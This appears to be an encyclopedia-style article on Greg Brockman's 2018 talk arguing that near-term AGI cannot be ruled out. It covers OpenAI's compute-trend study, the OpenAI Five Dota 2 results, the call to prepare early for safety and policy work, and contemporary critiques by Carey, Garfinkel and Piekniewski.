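# Greg Brockman's 2018 talk "Can We Rule Out Near-Term AGI?"

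## The talk, its speaker and the surviving record

"Can We Rule Out Near-Term AGI?" is a 2018 talk by Greg Brockman, who was then chief technology officer of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory he had co-founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine that can do most of the work people do. Brockman concluded that near-term AGI was highly uncertain but a serious possibility. In related statements from 2018 and early 2019, he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever added that work on the safety and policy problems of AGI should therefore begin before anyone builds it.

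To answer "no" to the question in the title, Brockman only had to show that nobody had good enough grounds for confidence that AGI was far away. This was a fairly low bar, since he did not have to show that AGI was close or even likely. Such confidence was common at the time. In his written evidence to Congress in June 2018, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he complained that many established voices in the field were trying to calm panic about AGI by calling it nothing to worry about, or "unfathomably far off".

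### Brockman and OpenAI in 2018

Brockman came to AI from software engineering. According to his speaker's biography for *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018), a keynote he gave that September, he studied mathematics at Harvard and computer science at MIT and became chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) that he dropped out of MIT to join Stripe and, as a founding engineer, helped it grow from four people to 250. When he left to work on AI, he had to learn the field from scratch, so he read books on the fundamentals of machine learning and got back in touch with researchers he had befriended in college.

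Sutskever's background was in research. In 2012 he was on the team that trained a neural network to categorise images far better than any other method could, which set off the present era of AI. By the time he and Brockman wrote *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), he had worked in the field for sixteen years.

OpenAI was a non-profit, and Brockman described its three arms to Congress. The capabilities arm built AI systems. The safety arm developed techniques to make AGI-level systems behave as their human operators intend. It had recently produced a proof of concept for letting people monitor the behaviour of advanced AI, and it had worked with DeepMind, Alphabet's AI subsidiary, on systems that learn from the implicit preferences of human trainers. The policy arm studied the social challenges of AGI and informed policymakers. It had just co-written a report on how malicious actors could misuse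 AI.

In its Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Interpreting the Charter, Brockman also argued that if AGI produced as much value as a hundred Microsofts, the returns beyond some point should not belong to a small group, because the rest of humanity would have shared the risks.

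Brockman worked for an organisation whose whole purpose assumed that people could build AGI, and which benefited when others came to agree. He and Sutskever published their essay on the day OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new legal structure meant in particular to raise more capital, and they ended the main text by inviting readers to apply for jobs. This does not affect whether the argument is sound, but it is a reason to pay more attention to the evidence than to how convinced Brockman and Sutskever were.

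### The terms of the argument

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's examples for Congress were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. The definition concerns output and doesn't require consciousness, and the word "most" leaves room for jobs that the system does badly. VentureBeat's profile of Brockman used a stricter definition, in which AGI means systems that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition and fail VentureBeat's, so people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they define it differently. Brockman told Congress that the post-AGI world was "more of an arbitrary marker" than a destination.

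People usually contrast narrow AI, which handles one task, with general AI, which handles many. Brockman added a second scale, competence, which is whether a system can solve hard tasks or only easy ones. He linked the two scales by saying that developers trying to solve harder problems had ended up with increasingly general learning systems, because they supplied less knowledge by hand and let the machine learn more on its own. If he is right, pursuing difficult tasks leads to general systems even when nobody sets out to build one.

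A sceptic can question the word "general". Brockman's example was that a system able to learn image recognition at a record-setting level could learn speech recognition just as well. That shows a general method, which engineers can apply to many tasks one at a time. AGI in OpenAI's sense needs more than this, since starting a company requires many abilities at once. The argument depends partly on how far the first kind of generality is evidence for the second.

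A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data. For example, it can learn to categorise images from a large number of images that people have already categorised. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers of units, and it has been the dominant approach to AI since 2012. Brockman dated the form of neural network in use in 2018 to the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny networks that solved no interesting problems. He attributed deep learning's rise in 2012 to faster computers.

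Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. OpenAI estimated that compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about elevenfold a year. Brockman gave 18 months as the doubling time for Moore's law, the historical pace of progress in computer hardware, which is about 1.6-fold growth a year.

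No definition of "near-term" survives, and no known source for the talk attaches a year to the term. The closest thing to a number in the related statements is Brockman's remark to Congress that the current way of computing allowed substantial increases in compute every year for at least five more years, which is a forecast about computers rather than AGI. In the 2019 essay, Sutskever wrote of realising that AGI might arrive "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime".

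### Date, venue and contents

The earliest dated trace of the talk is a YouTube link that a user named ShardPhoenix posted to a discussion forum on 9 November 2018, under the title "Open AI: Can we rule out near-term AGI?". GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, lists the post. The video was therefore online by that day, but the talk could be days or months older. If Brockman drew on OpenAI's own study of training compute, which he described to Congress in June as a recent release, he gave the talk between that study's publication and early November.

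The forum listing names OpenAI but not Brockman. A better source for the speaker's identity is a late 2018 newsletter by Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing. That issue, *ML on code, Understanding RNNs, Deep Latent Variable Models*, included the talk in the month's recommended viewing.

The venue of Brockman's talk is unknown. Neither the forum listing nor the newsletter gives one, and no event page or transcript for the talk has been found. There is no firm evidence that he gave it at MIT. The item just above Brockman's in Ruder's newsletter is a two-hour lecture that Stephen Wolfram gave for MIT's course on AGI, and a reader could easily confuse the two. The September keynote in San Francisco is a stronger candidate because its subject is so close, but it had a different title and nothing connects the YouTube video to it. O'Reilly's *OpenAI and the path toward safe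 AGI* is a highlight from that keynote, and the full recording is on O'Reilly's learning platform.

There are two direct sources for the talk's contents, both short. One is the published description of the talk. It begins by describing a "forgotten history" in which neural networks improved steadily over sixty years despite setbacks, and ends with a call to take the prospect of dramatic near-term progress seriously.

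The other source is Ruder's summary. Ruder wrote that Brockman reviews the successes of deep learning and the increasing compute used to train models, and considers whether these trends will continue. Ruder puts the conclusion on its own line: "While highly uncertain, near-term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." The wording is probably Brockman's, since Ruder sets off lines from other people's articles and lectures in the same way elsewhere in the issue.

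The description's account of steady improvement seems to conflict with the 2019 essay, in which Brockman and Sutskever wrote that progress in AI had "stalled multiple times" over the past sixty years, until people came to see the field as one that would not deliver. Both accounts can be true if the description concerns neural networks and the essay concerns AI as a whole. Brockman's testimony points towards that reading, because he described the technique of the 1980s as sound and the computers as too small.

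If this history is right and a shortage of compute caused the old disappointments, then rapid growth in compute removes the obstacle, and past failures are weak evidence about the future. If missing ideas caused them, a bigger computer may only bring researchers to the next missing idea sooner. Brockman told Congress that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction" about whether more compute and near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI, or whether it would have to wait for some further breakthrough.

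### The sister statements

Four sister statements by Brockman and Sutskever make the same case as the talk, and more of them survives.

- **June 2018.** Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. His written evidence includes a section on why AGI could come sooner than most people expected, and it closes with policy recommendations.
- **6 September 2018.** Brockman gave a fifteen-minute keynote at O'Reilly's Artificial Intelligence Conference in San Francisco, on the increasing generality of OpenAI's systems and what it implied for planning safe AGI.
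- **9 November 2018.** Sutskever opened the AI Frontiers conference in San Jose with a fifty-minute keynote on OpenAI's recent results, which AI Frontiers' *Schedule* (2018) lists under the title "Recent Advances in Deep Learning and AI from OpenAI".
- **March 2019.** Brockman and Sutskever published "The OpenAI Mission", in which they argued that the progress of deep learning was reason enough to treat AGI as a serious prospect, while granting that its distance was "hard to know".

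Brockman discussed many of the same topics again in a long live interview with This Week in Startups, *TWiST Live! OpenAI Greg Brockman on rapid acceleration toward artificial general intelligence*, dated 8 December 2018. The show notes mention the growth of compute, OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, and the risks of malice, competition and unintended consequences.

These statements are close enough to the talk to help fill gaps in the record. The abstracts of the two autumn keynotes, by different speakers for different conferences, feature the same three achievements: a system that plays Dota 2, a robot hand, and a system for language. Brockman's abstract adds the 3.5-month doubling time, and Sutskever's adds an overview of the field's history of progress. OpenAI evidently had a standard set of material by then. Ruder reports that the talk covered successes of deep learning and then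 the growth of compute, which fits that material well, as does the historical opening of the published description. Brockman very likely included the doubling time in the talk.

The talk's details are less certain, because Brockman's examples changed over the year. In June he put OpenAI's Dota system at the semi-professional level, while in the abstract for September he had OpenAI's systems holding their own against professionals. Since the talk has no firm date, it could have contained either version. It is also uncertain whether the talk included OpenAI's definition of AGI or the case for starting safety and policy work early. Both come from the related statements, and neither appears in Ruder's summary or in what the published description is known to contain. Brockman very likely held these views when he gave the talk, since he had put them to Congress in June and repeated them in print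 the following March. Only the recording could establish how much time he gave them on stage and how he worded them.

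## The evidence offered in 2018

The argument has three premises and a conclusion. Brockman and Sutskever stated all four in 2018, but the short record of the talk itself supports some of them better than others.

1. Neural networks are one simple technique that keeps improving as it gets bigger. Brockman put this to Congress in June 2018, when he called the neural network a "single, simple idea" that was matching more and more human capability as it scaled. The closest match from the talk is the published description, with its sixty years of steady improvement.
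2. The compute available to these networks is growing very fast. This comes from the talk, since Ruder's summary mentions the increasing compute used to train models. The figures come from the testimony and from the abstract of Brockman's September keynote.
3. Neural networks have repeatedly broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable. Sutskever said this in his November keynote, according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a news report on the speech. For the talk, Ruder mentions only a review of deep learning's successes.
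4. So nobody can be confident that progress will stop short of AGI. This is the thought behind the talk's conclusion as Ruder gives it. Sutskever used almost the same words in November, and Brockman had made the point to Congress in June.

Ben Garfinkel also reported, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, that Brockman had used the compute trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible, which is outside evidence that Brockman connected the second premise to the conclusion. Garfinkel himself thought the trend proved little.

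The conclusion is an extrapolation from the premises. A technique that has improved with every increase in size so far can still level off before it reaches AGI. Brockman's argument is consistent with this, since he claimed only that no one in 2018 knew where the improvement would level off.

Much depends on whether bigger networks gain new abilities or just do the same things a little more accurately. Brockman gave an example of a new ability in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and it also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as the best existing systems. A slightly smaller network did not learn to do this. Brockman expected faster hardware to bring more "qualitatively different behaviors", but he admitted that nobody knew what a slightly larger model would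 do, because nobody could run one yet. If abilities appear this abruptly, predicting that they will arrive soon is as hard as ruling it out.

When VentureBeat asked whether existing methods could reach human-level intelligence, he replied that everything so far had involved simple ideas, that nobody knew whether they were the right ones, and that the field was "in a bit of a fog".

### From the perceptron to 2012

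The history behind the argument starts with the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections. OpenAI later extended *AI and Compute* (2018), its study of training compute, back to the perceptron in 1959. The extended study also includes NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. The compute used to train such systems doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

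The stalls that Brockman and Sutskever wrote about in 2019 hardly show up in these figures. OpenAI found that "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and investment fell, had only a small effect on the compute used to train models. This fits the talk's "forgotten history" of steady improvement. However, the figures measure only compute, which can grow every year without networks becoming useful. The early estimates are also rough, since OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

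Brockman thought the technique of the 1980s had needed faster computers. Those computers made possible AlexNet, the 2012 network that Sutskever helped to build. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which draw images for video games. It also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, so faster computers alone would not have been enough.

Brockman told Congress that neural networks still had a lot of room to grow. In 2018 they usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, though he warned that the two numbers were not directly comparable.

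### The "AI and Compute" study

OpenAI published "AI and Compute" on 16 May 2018. The study estimates how much arithmetic went into training a single model, because OpenAI thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations.

The study's chart plots fifteen systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, in 2017. OpenAI picked fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. The trend therefore describes the most compute-intensive projects and is weak evidence about typical ones.

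Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For AlexNet the sum is:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion add-multiplies × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

The factor of 2 counts additions and multiplications separately. The factor of 3 covers both the forward run through the network and the backward one that adjusts its connections. When a paper gave too little detail for this method, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical maximum speed. The two methods agree well for AlexNet, giving 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

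| System | Task | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Atari games | 0.000027 |
| AlexNet | Image classification | 0.0054–0.0058 |
| VGG | Image classification | 0.098–0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.25–0.30 |
| Xception | Image classification | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automatic design of networks | 22–31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | Translation | 79 |

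The top of the chart is at roughly 1,600 to 1,700 petaflop/s-days, calculated as 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Brockman told VentureBeat that the increase was like a smartphone battery's life going from one day to 800 years (300,000 days is a little over 800 years).

The other figures that Brockman gave Congress are consistent too. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which take about 64 months at 3.5 months each. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 12-fold, which is the figure he gave for Moore's law. His "past six years" described this period loosely, because six full years of 3.5-month doublings would have given a rise of about 1.5 million-fold.

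OpenAI later changed some of these numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and said that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The corrected study gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, a two-year Moore's law and a 7-fold increase. Repeating the calculation with the new figures gives about 6-fold, so OpenAI's 7 probably assumes a slightly longer period. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because it only raises the growth rate from about elevenfold a year to between eleven- and twelvefold.

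Measurement error doesn't undermine the trend either. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Even if its figure for AlexNet was three times too low and its figure for the largest system three times too high, the true rise would still be about 33,000-fold, or fifteen doublings in 64 months, one every 4.3 months.

If ordinary hardware progress accounts for a factor of 12 in the growth of computing power, a factor of about 25,000 remains. OpenAI attributed the trend partly to specialised chips but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large results used between one and eight graphics chips in 2012–2014, and between ten and a hundred in 2014–2016. New methods then spread the work across many more chips.

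This kind of growth depends on budgets, and OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it, as some critics soon argued in more detail. But OpenAI was optimistic about the short term, because the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would not continue in the short term, and the talk applies the same reasoning to AGI.

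Brockman also told Congress that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI computers, mostly with proven technology. He added that compute could increasingly substitute for scarce data, because the training data from a simulated robot or a game is limited only by the number of computers running it. If compute and data both become plentiful, the main remaining obstacle is algorithms, which Brockman said were in a fog.

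Some of the best new algorithms needed very little compute. The current version of OpenAI's study, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, lists several, including the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's language models. The transformer was introduced in a 2017 paper and used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute. This was many thousands of times less than the largest system on the chart, so anyone who watched only the compute trend that year would have missed it.

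### Results in vision, language and robotics

Image classification was the clearest of the barriers in the third premise. In his November keynote, Sutskever said that the error rate on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. The second figure probably comes from *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2017), in which Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues reached 3.08% by combining four networks. This is a "top-5" error rate, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. Brockman gave Congress a similar comparison, from 75% accuracy in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, and put human accuracy at around 95%. The networks had overtaken people at this test, but it only involves matching photographs to a fixed list of labels.

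Synced reports that Sutskever cited a rise in English-to-French translation scores from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's wording overlaps with that of human translators. This gain is harder to interpret than the ImageNet result, because a good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the human one. The commercial evidence is easier to interpret. Brockman told Congress that Google Translate had improved significantly when it switched to neural networks in 2016, and that Facebook had improved its own translations in the same way a year later.

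Image generation had improved just as visibly. According to Brockman, the best artificial faces were low-resolution in 2014, but by 2017 people had trouble telling artificial faces from photographs. Sutskever showed pictures from BigGAN, a system that produced detailed images 512 pixels square. Neither offered a score comparable to the one for ImageNet, so this evidence rested mostly on how the pictures looked.

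For robotics, OpenAI had a robot hand that could turn a block in its fingers. The network that controlled the hand trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a physical robot (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI trained it with Rapid, the same software it used for Dota 2. As in Brockman's example of image and speech recognition, the method was general, but each task still needed its own network.

OpenAI's new language model was important mainly for how it learned. Earlier systems relied on examples that people had labelled by hand, but this one learned from thousands of unlabelled books. Brockman hoped that such models would eventually learn from the whole internet. But in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that scaling up GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, was unlikely to produce full reasoning. People can think for longer to get a better answer, and GPT-2 had no equivalent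 of this. He did not know whether fixing this would take a small adjustment or decades of new ideas.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's most ambitious result in 2018 was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one "hero". OpenAI picked the game partly for practical reasons. Brockman told Y Combinator that he went down a list of the most popular games on a streaming site until he found one that ran on Linux and let outside programs interact with it.

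Dota 2 is much harder for a machine than chess or Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why:

- A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five takes around 20,000 steps. Chess usually lasts 80 moves and Go 150.
- Each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing.
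- At each step OpenAI Five takes in about 16,000 values and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A chess player has around 35 legal moves and a Go player around 250.

OpenAI Five learned by self-play. Five copies of one network, each controlling one hero, began by acting at random. They received rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, and training made the actions that led to rewards more likely. The system played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions, so that it didn't forget how to beat earlier strategies. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system in June, it was playing 180 years' worth of games every day on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores. Brockman told Congress that each day's play equaled the combined lifetime play of a hundred professionals.

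Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, told Y Combinator that for OpenAI's earlier one-against-one version, a colleague had spent three months writing a bot by hand, and a learning system then beat it after a week or two of work. The five-a-side result was more surprising, because OpenAI's own researchers had believed that planning over such long games would require fundamentally new algorithms. They found that an existing algorithm could do it at a large enough scale. This is the best example of an "insurmountable" barrier being overcome, because the researchers themselves said they had been wrong.

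By June OpenAI Five had won two of its first three games against an amateur team and two of three against a semi-professional one. Brockman's testimony that month prematurely listed five-a-side Dota among the games in which AI could "rival the top human players". On 5 August the system won a best-of-three match against a team of players in the top 0.05%, most of them former or current professionals (OpenAI, 2018). It lost the third game after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes.

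Later that month it played two games at The International, the Dota world championship, and lost both. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it lost first to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes, then to a group of Chinese stars in 45. OpenAI stressed that the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* pointed out that both human teams spent some time trapping the bots in situations they could not escape.

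These defeats were the latest results against top professionals when the video of Brockman's talk appeared online. In his September abstract, Brockman claimed that OpenAI's systems were holding their own against professionals, which was a generous description after two losses.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil on 13 April 2019. OpenAI attributed the improvement since August 2018 mainly to eight times more training compute. By then the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota. Berner and colleagues put its total training compute at about 770 petaflop/s-days, some 140,000 times as much as AlexNet's.

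More compute turned a losing system into a champion in eight months, which looks like strong support for the first premise, but a second experiment complicates that reading. OpenAI had kept changing the system during its ten months of training, so Berner and colleagues trained a new one from scratch with the final design. The new system used about a fifth of the compute and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Much of the original compute had gone into finding out how to build the system.

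The champions also played a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items the system bought. It received data directly from the game instead of from a screen, and it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a typical person. The small pool of heroes is the most serious limit. OpenAI spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes, but its play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG.

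Berner and colleagues accepted that one match could not prove a broad understanding of the game, so OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often when they were already losing, but it still won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it. The weaknesses professionals had exploited in August were evidently much harder to find by April, at least with those 17 heroes.

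OpenAI Five was therefore a narrow system produced by a fairly general method. It could only play Dota, though it could cooperate with human teammates without being trained to do so. Berner and colleagues expected the method to work for any two-team contest that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That condition excludes most of the work in OpenAI's definition of AGI, because nobody can simulate tasks like building a company or negotiating a business deal at that scale.

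## The call to prepare early, its reception and its results

### From possibility to preparation

The call to prepare early survives only in related statements and in OpenAI's compute study. OpenAI made it most directly in the study, writing that even a "reasonable potential" for rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use immediately.

A bare possibility justifies very little. Nobody can rule out that astronomers will find a large asteroid heading for Earth next year, but that alone doesn't tell a government how much to spend on asteroid defence. The step to preparation depends on four further claims:

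- AGI would have enormous effects, good or bad.
- The chance that it arrives soon is more than negligible.
- Preparation takes years, so people who wait for clear signs will start too late.
- Early work actually helps.

OpenAI argued publicly that the stakes were high. Brockman told Congress that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the world of the 1500s. He thought the change could happen so fast that people would end up with a bad outcome before they realised it was coming.

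OpenAI also used the evidence on compute and deep learning to argue that near-term AGI was a "serious possibility", but it never gave a number, and the phrase could mean 5% or 50%. The difference doesn't matter for some purposes. Synced quoted the philosopher Vincent Müller, president of the European Association for Cognitive Systems, who said that if the stakes of a malicious AGI are so high, even a 3% chance is enough to motivate research. That threshold is reasonable for funding some researchers, but a government would want a higher probability before it reorganised an economy.

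The claim that preparation takes years was mostly an assumption. Brockman and Sutskever supported it only by arguing that powerful systems are hard to change once people are using them, as engineers found when they tried to add security to the internet. This is a good reason to solve the safety problems before anyone deploys an AGI, but it doesn't show how far in advance the work must start. Brockman had admitted to Congress that no one knew whether making AGI safe would be easy or "unimaginably difficult".

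He was therefore relying on uncertainty about both when AGI would arrive and how long the safety work would take. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and a 50% chance that the safety work would take most of that time. If the two are independent, multiplying them gives about a 5% chance that AGI comes within the decade and a late start leaves too little time. That may still be enough to justify preparing early, given the stakes, but it is lower than the probability people usually argue about, which is the chance of AGI arriving at all in that period.

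In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman explained why early work might help. He argued that whatever inventors create, someone else would have created a little later, so their real influence is on the conditions under which a technology is created. His example was the internet, whose academic founders valued openness, which shaped it for about forty years.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk in London, Garfinkel (2018) doubted that an important technology always offers this kind of influence. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done very little that would foreseeably improve the world today. Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because so few people, probably under a hundred, were doing it with the very long term in mind. He also rejected the argument that AGI was too far away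 to work on, since nobody could be confident about the timing.

### Three risks and two requests

Brockman and Sutskever named three risks in their 2019 essay, which Sutskever had also listed in his November 2018 keynote: an AGI could pursue goals that its operator had specified badly, malicious people could subvert a deployed AGI, or the economy could grow out of control without improving human lives. They compared an AGI to a "hyper-effective company", which can do great good but, if unchecked, can also cut down rainforests or get children smoking.

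Technical research helps mainly with badly specified goals, a problem Brockman was hopeful about on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Nobody can write down the rules for telling a cat from a dog, but networks learn to do it from examples, and OpenAI's early experiments suggested that they could learn human preferences the same way. He accepted that success would leave a political problem, because if an AGI does whatever its operator wants, the most important question is who operates it.

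One of Brockman's two requests at the hearing on 26 June 2018 was for policymakers to invest in measuring where the field of AI was, how quickly progress was accelerating and what obstacles lay ahead. OpenAI was already helping to develop the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field.

He also asked them to lay the foundations for international coordination, because the effects of AGI would cross borders. He was particularly worried about a military arms race, which would pressure countries to deploy an AGI before they had checked that it was safe. He again thought measurement was the most practical place to begin. If each government had a team measuring AI, those teams would have good reason to talk to one another, harmonise their methods and develop global standards.

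Calling for measurement fits the argument well, because if nobody knows how near AGI is, it is worth paying to find out, whether AGI is five years away or fifty. The request was also modest for someone who expected the biggest change since the 1500s, and it put no limits on what OpenAI could build.

Brockman made that last point explicit in early 2019, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was time for measurement and not yet for regulation. He wanted existing regulators to handle narrow applications such as self-driving cars. For AGI, he wanted governments to learn about the technology first, through bodies like NIST, the US standards agency, because early rules could easily "smother a budding field". He expected the time for rules to come but found it hard to predict how.

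This fits poorly with the rest of his case, because the argument for starting safety research early seems to apply to regulation too. Laws take years to write, just as the research may take years to do. Brockman also named no measurement that would show the time for regulation had come.

### The response in 2018 and 2019

No review or rebuttal of the talk itself is known. Ruder recommended it in his newsletter. Among known critics, Garfinkel came closest to discussing it, with a passing reference to Brockman's argument for "near-term AGI". The other responses from these years are to OpenAI's statements of the same argument elsewhere, or to the general idea that AGI might be near.

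Congress listened politely to the call to prepare early. In his *Opening Statement*, Daniel Lipinski (2018) agreed that growing computing power was quickly extending what AI could do. He believed AI was the stuff of dreams but strongly feared it could also be the stuff of nightmares. However, IPWatchdog (2018) reported that the discussion centred on AI's effects on the workforce and society, which lawmakers can worry about without having a view on AGI.

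#### How long anyone could pay for the trend

The most careful response came two weeks later from Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts. Carey asked how long anyone could afford to keep increasing training compute at the rate OpenAI had found. Compute for the largest experiments was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of a given amount of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, which gives:

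years left = (1.1 to 1.4) × log₁₀(most that anyone will spend ÷ $10 million)

Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold steps, so a company could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could last 5 to 6 years if it spent 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single experiment, which is about the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey's overall limit was 3.5 to 10 years. (His formula contains a small slip. The cost actually rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens the company and government limits by three to six months.)

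Carey quoted Brockman as telling the hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years with proven hardware, and called this "a bold prediction". In his written evidence, Brockman more cautiously predicted only "substantial increases" in compute each year for at least that long. On Carey's figures, five more years of the full trend would have raised the cost of one experiment to between $40 billion and $270 billion. A 2021 check, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, put the end of the trend at about the time OpenAI published the trend.

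OpenAI had already partly answered the point about cost. It noted that companies used most of their neural-network compute to run finished systems, so they could switch some of those chips to training. It thought the trend could last "several more years", which is close to Carey's range. It responded to the cost by looking for more money. Brockman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that about two years earlier OpenAI had begun to realise that building AGI would take many billions of dollars, more than a non-profit could raise.

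The other half of Carey's analysis was more favourable to Brockman. He estimated how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. He reasoned that with that much compute, a program that learned as efficiently as a person could learn what an eighteen-year-old knows, although nobody had such a program. The middle estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years, before the money ran out. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion, which was far out of reach.

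Carey also suggested a simpler test. Roughly six years of the trend separated AlexNet from AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who thinks the step from AlphaGo Zero to AGI is larger than the step from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero should expect AGI to take more than six years. Most people in 2018 would probably have said it was larger.

#### Whether more compute was good news

In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), published twelve days after OpenAI's study, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski read the same chart as evidence against deep learning. In the version VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way*, he argued that engineers could now train AlexNet in minutes, but that a network a thousand times bigger apparently didn't give qualitatively better results. He also pointed out that the systems at the top of the chart played games and needed much of their compute to generate data by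 simulation.

Brockman saw simulation as an advantage, because it turned compute into training data. In 2019 he also had a counterexample to the claim about size. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that GPT-2 was just a much larger version of the language model OpenAI had released the previous June, and that it had suddenly started to write coherent prose.

Garfinkel made a subtler version of Piekniewski's point. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012. If they learned that this had taken far more compute than they thought, they should conclude that each increase in compute produces less progress than they thought. By OpenAI's figures, compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, while Moore's law would have given a 12-fold rise, or about 3.6 doublings. Someone who had assumed the smaller rise would have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a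 factor of about five. If the growth in compute was also about to become unaffordable, progress should soon slow. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, such as drug discovery, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

One reply, from March 2019, treated a system's capability as the product of its compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the systems are more capable. Nobody can measure capability precisely, so people may have underestimated it. The reply also argued that total compute matters more than the return on each increase. If AGI becomes possible once machines have about as much compute as a brain, faster growth in compute brings that point closer.

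Garfinkel had anticipated this. The argument works only if someone can estimate the compute needed, show that the trend will reach it before the money runs out, and show that this much compute would be nearly sufficient. He found it very difficult to make all three convincing at once. Carey's estimates differ from one another by a factor of more than a hundred billion, which suggests that Garfinkel was right.

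The disagreement is about how to forecast. The compute study should discourage people who extrapolate from the results they have seen and encourage those who expect AGI at a certain level of compute. OpenAI is not known to have replied to Garfinkel, but it had written in the study that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas, and that massive compute sometimes just exposed the weaknesses of current algorithms.

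#### The pace of progress

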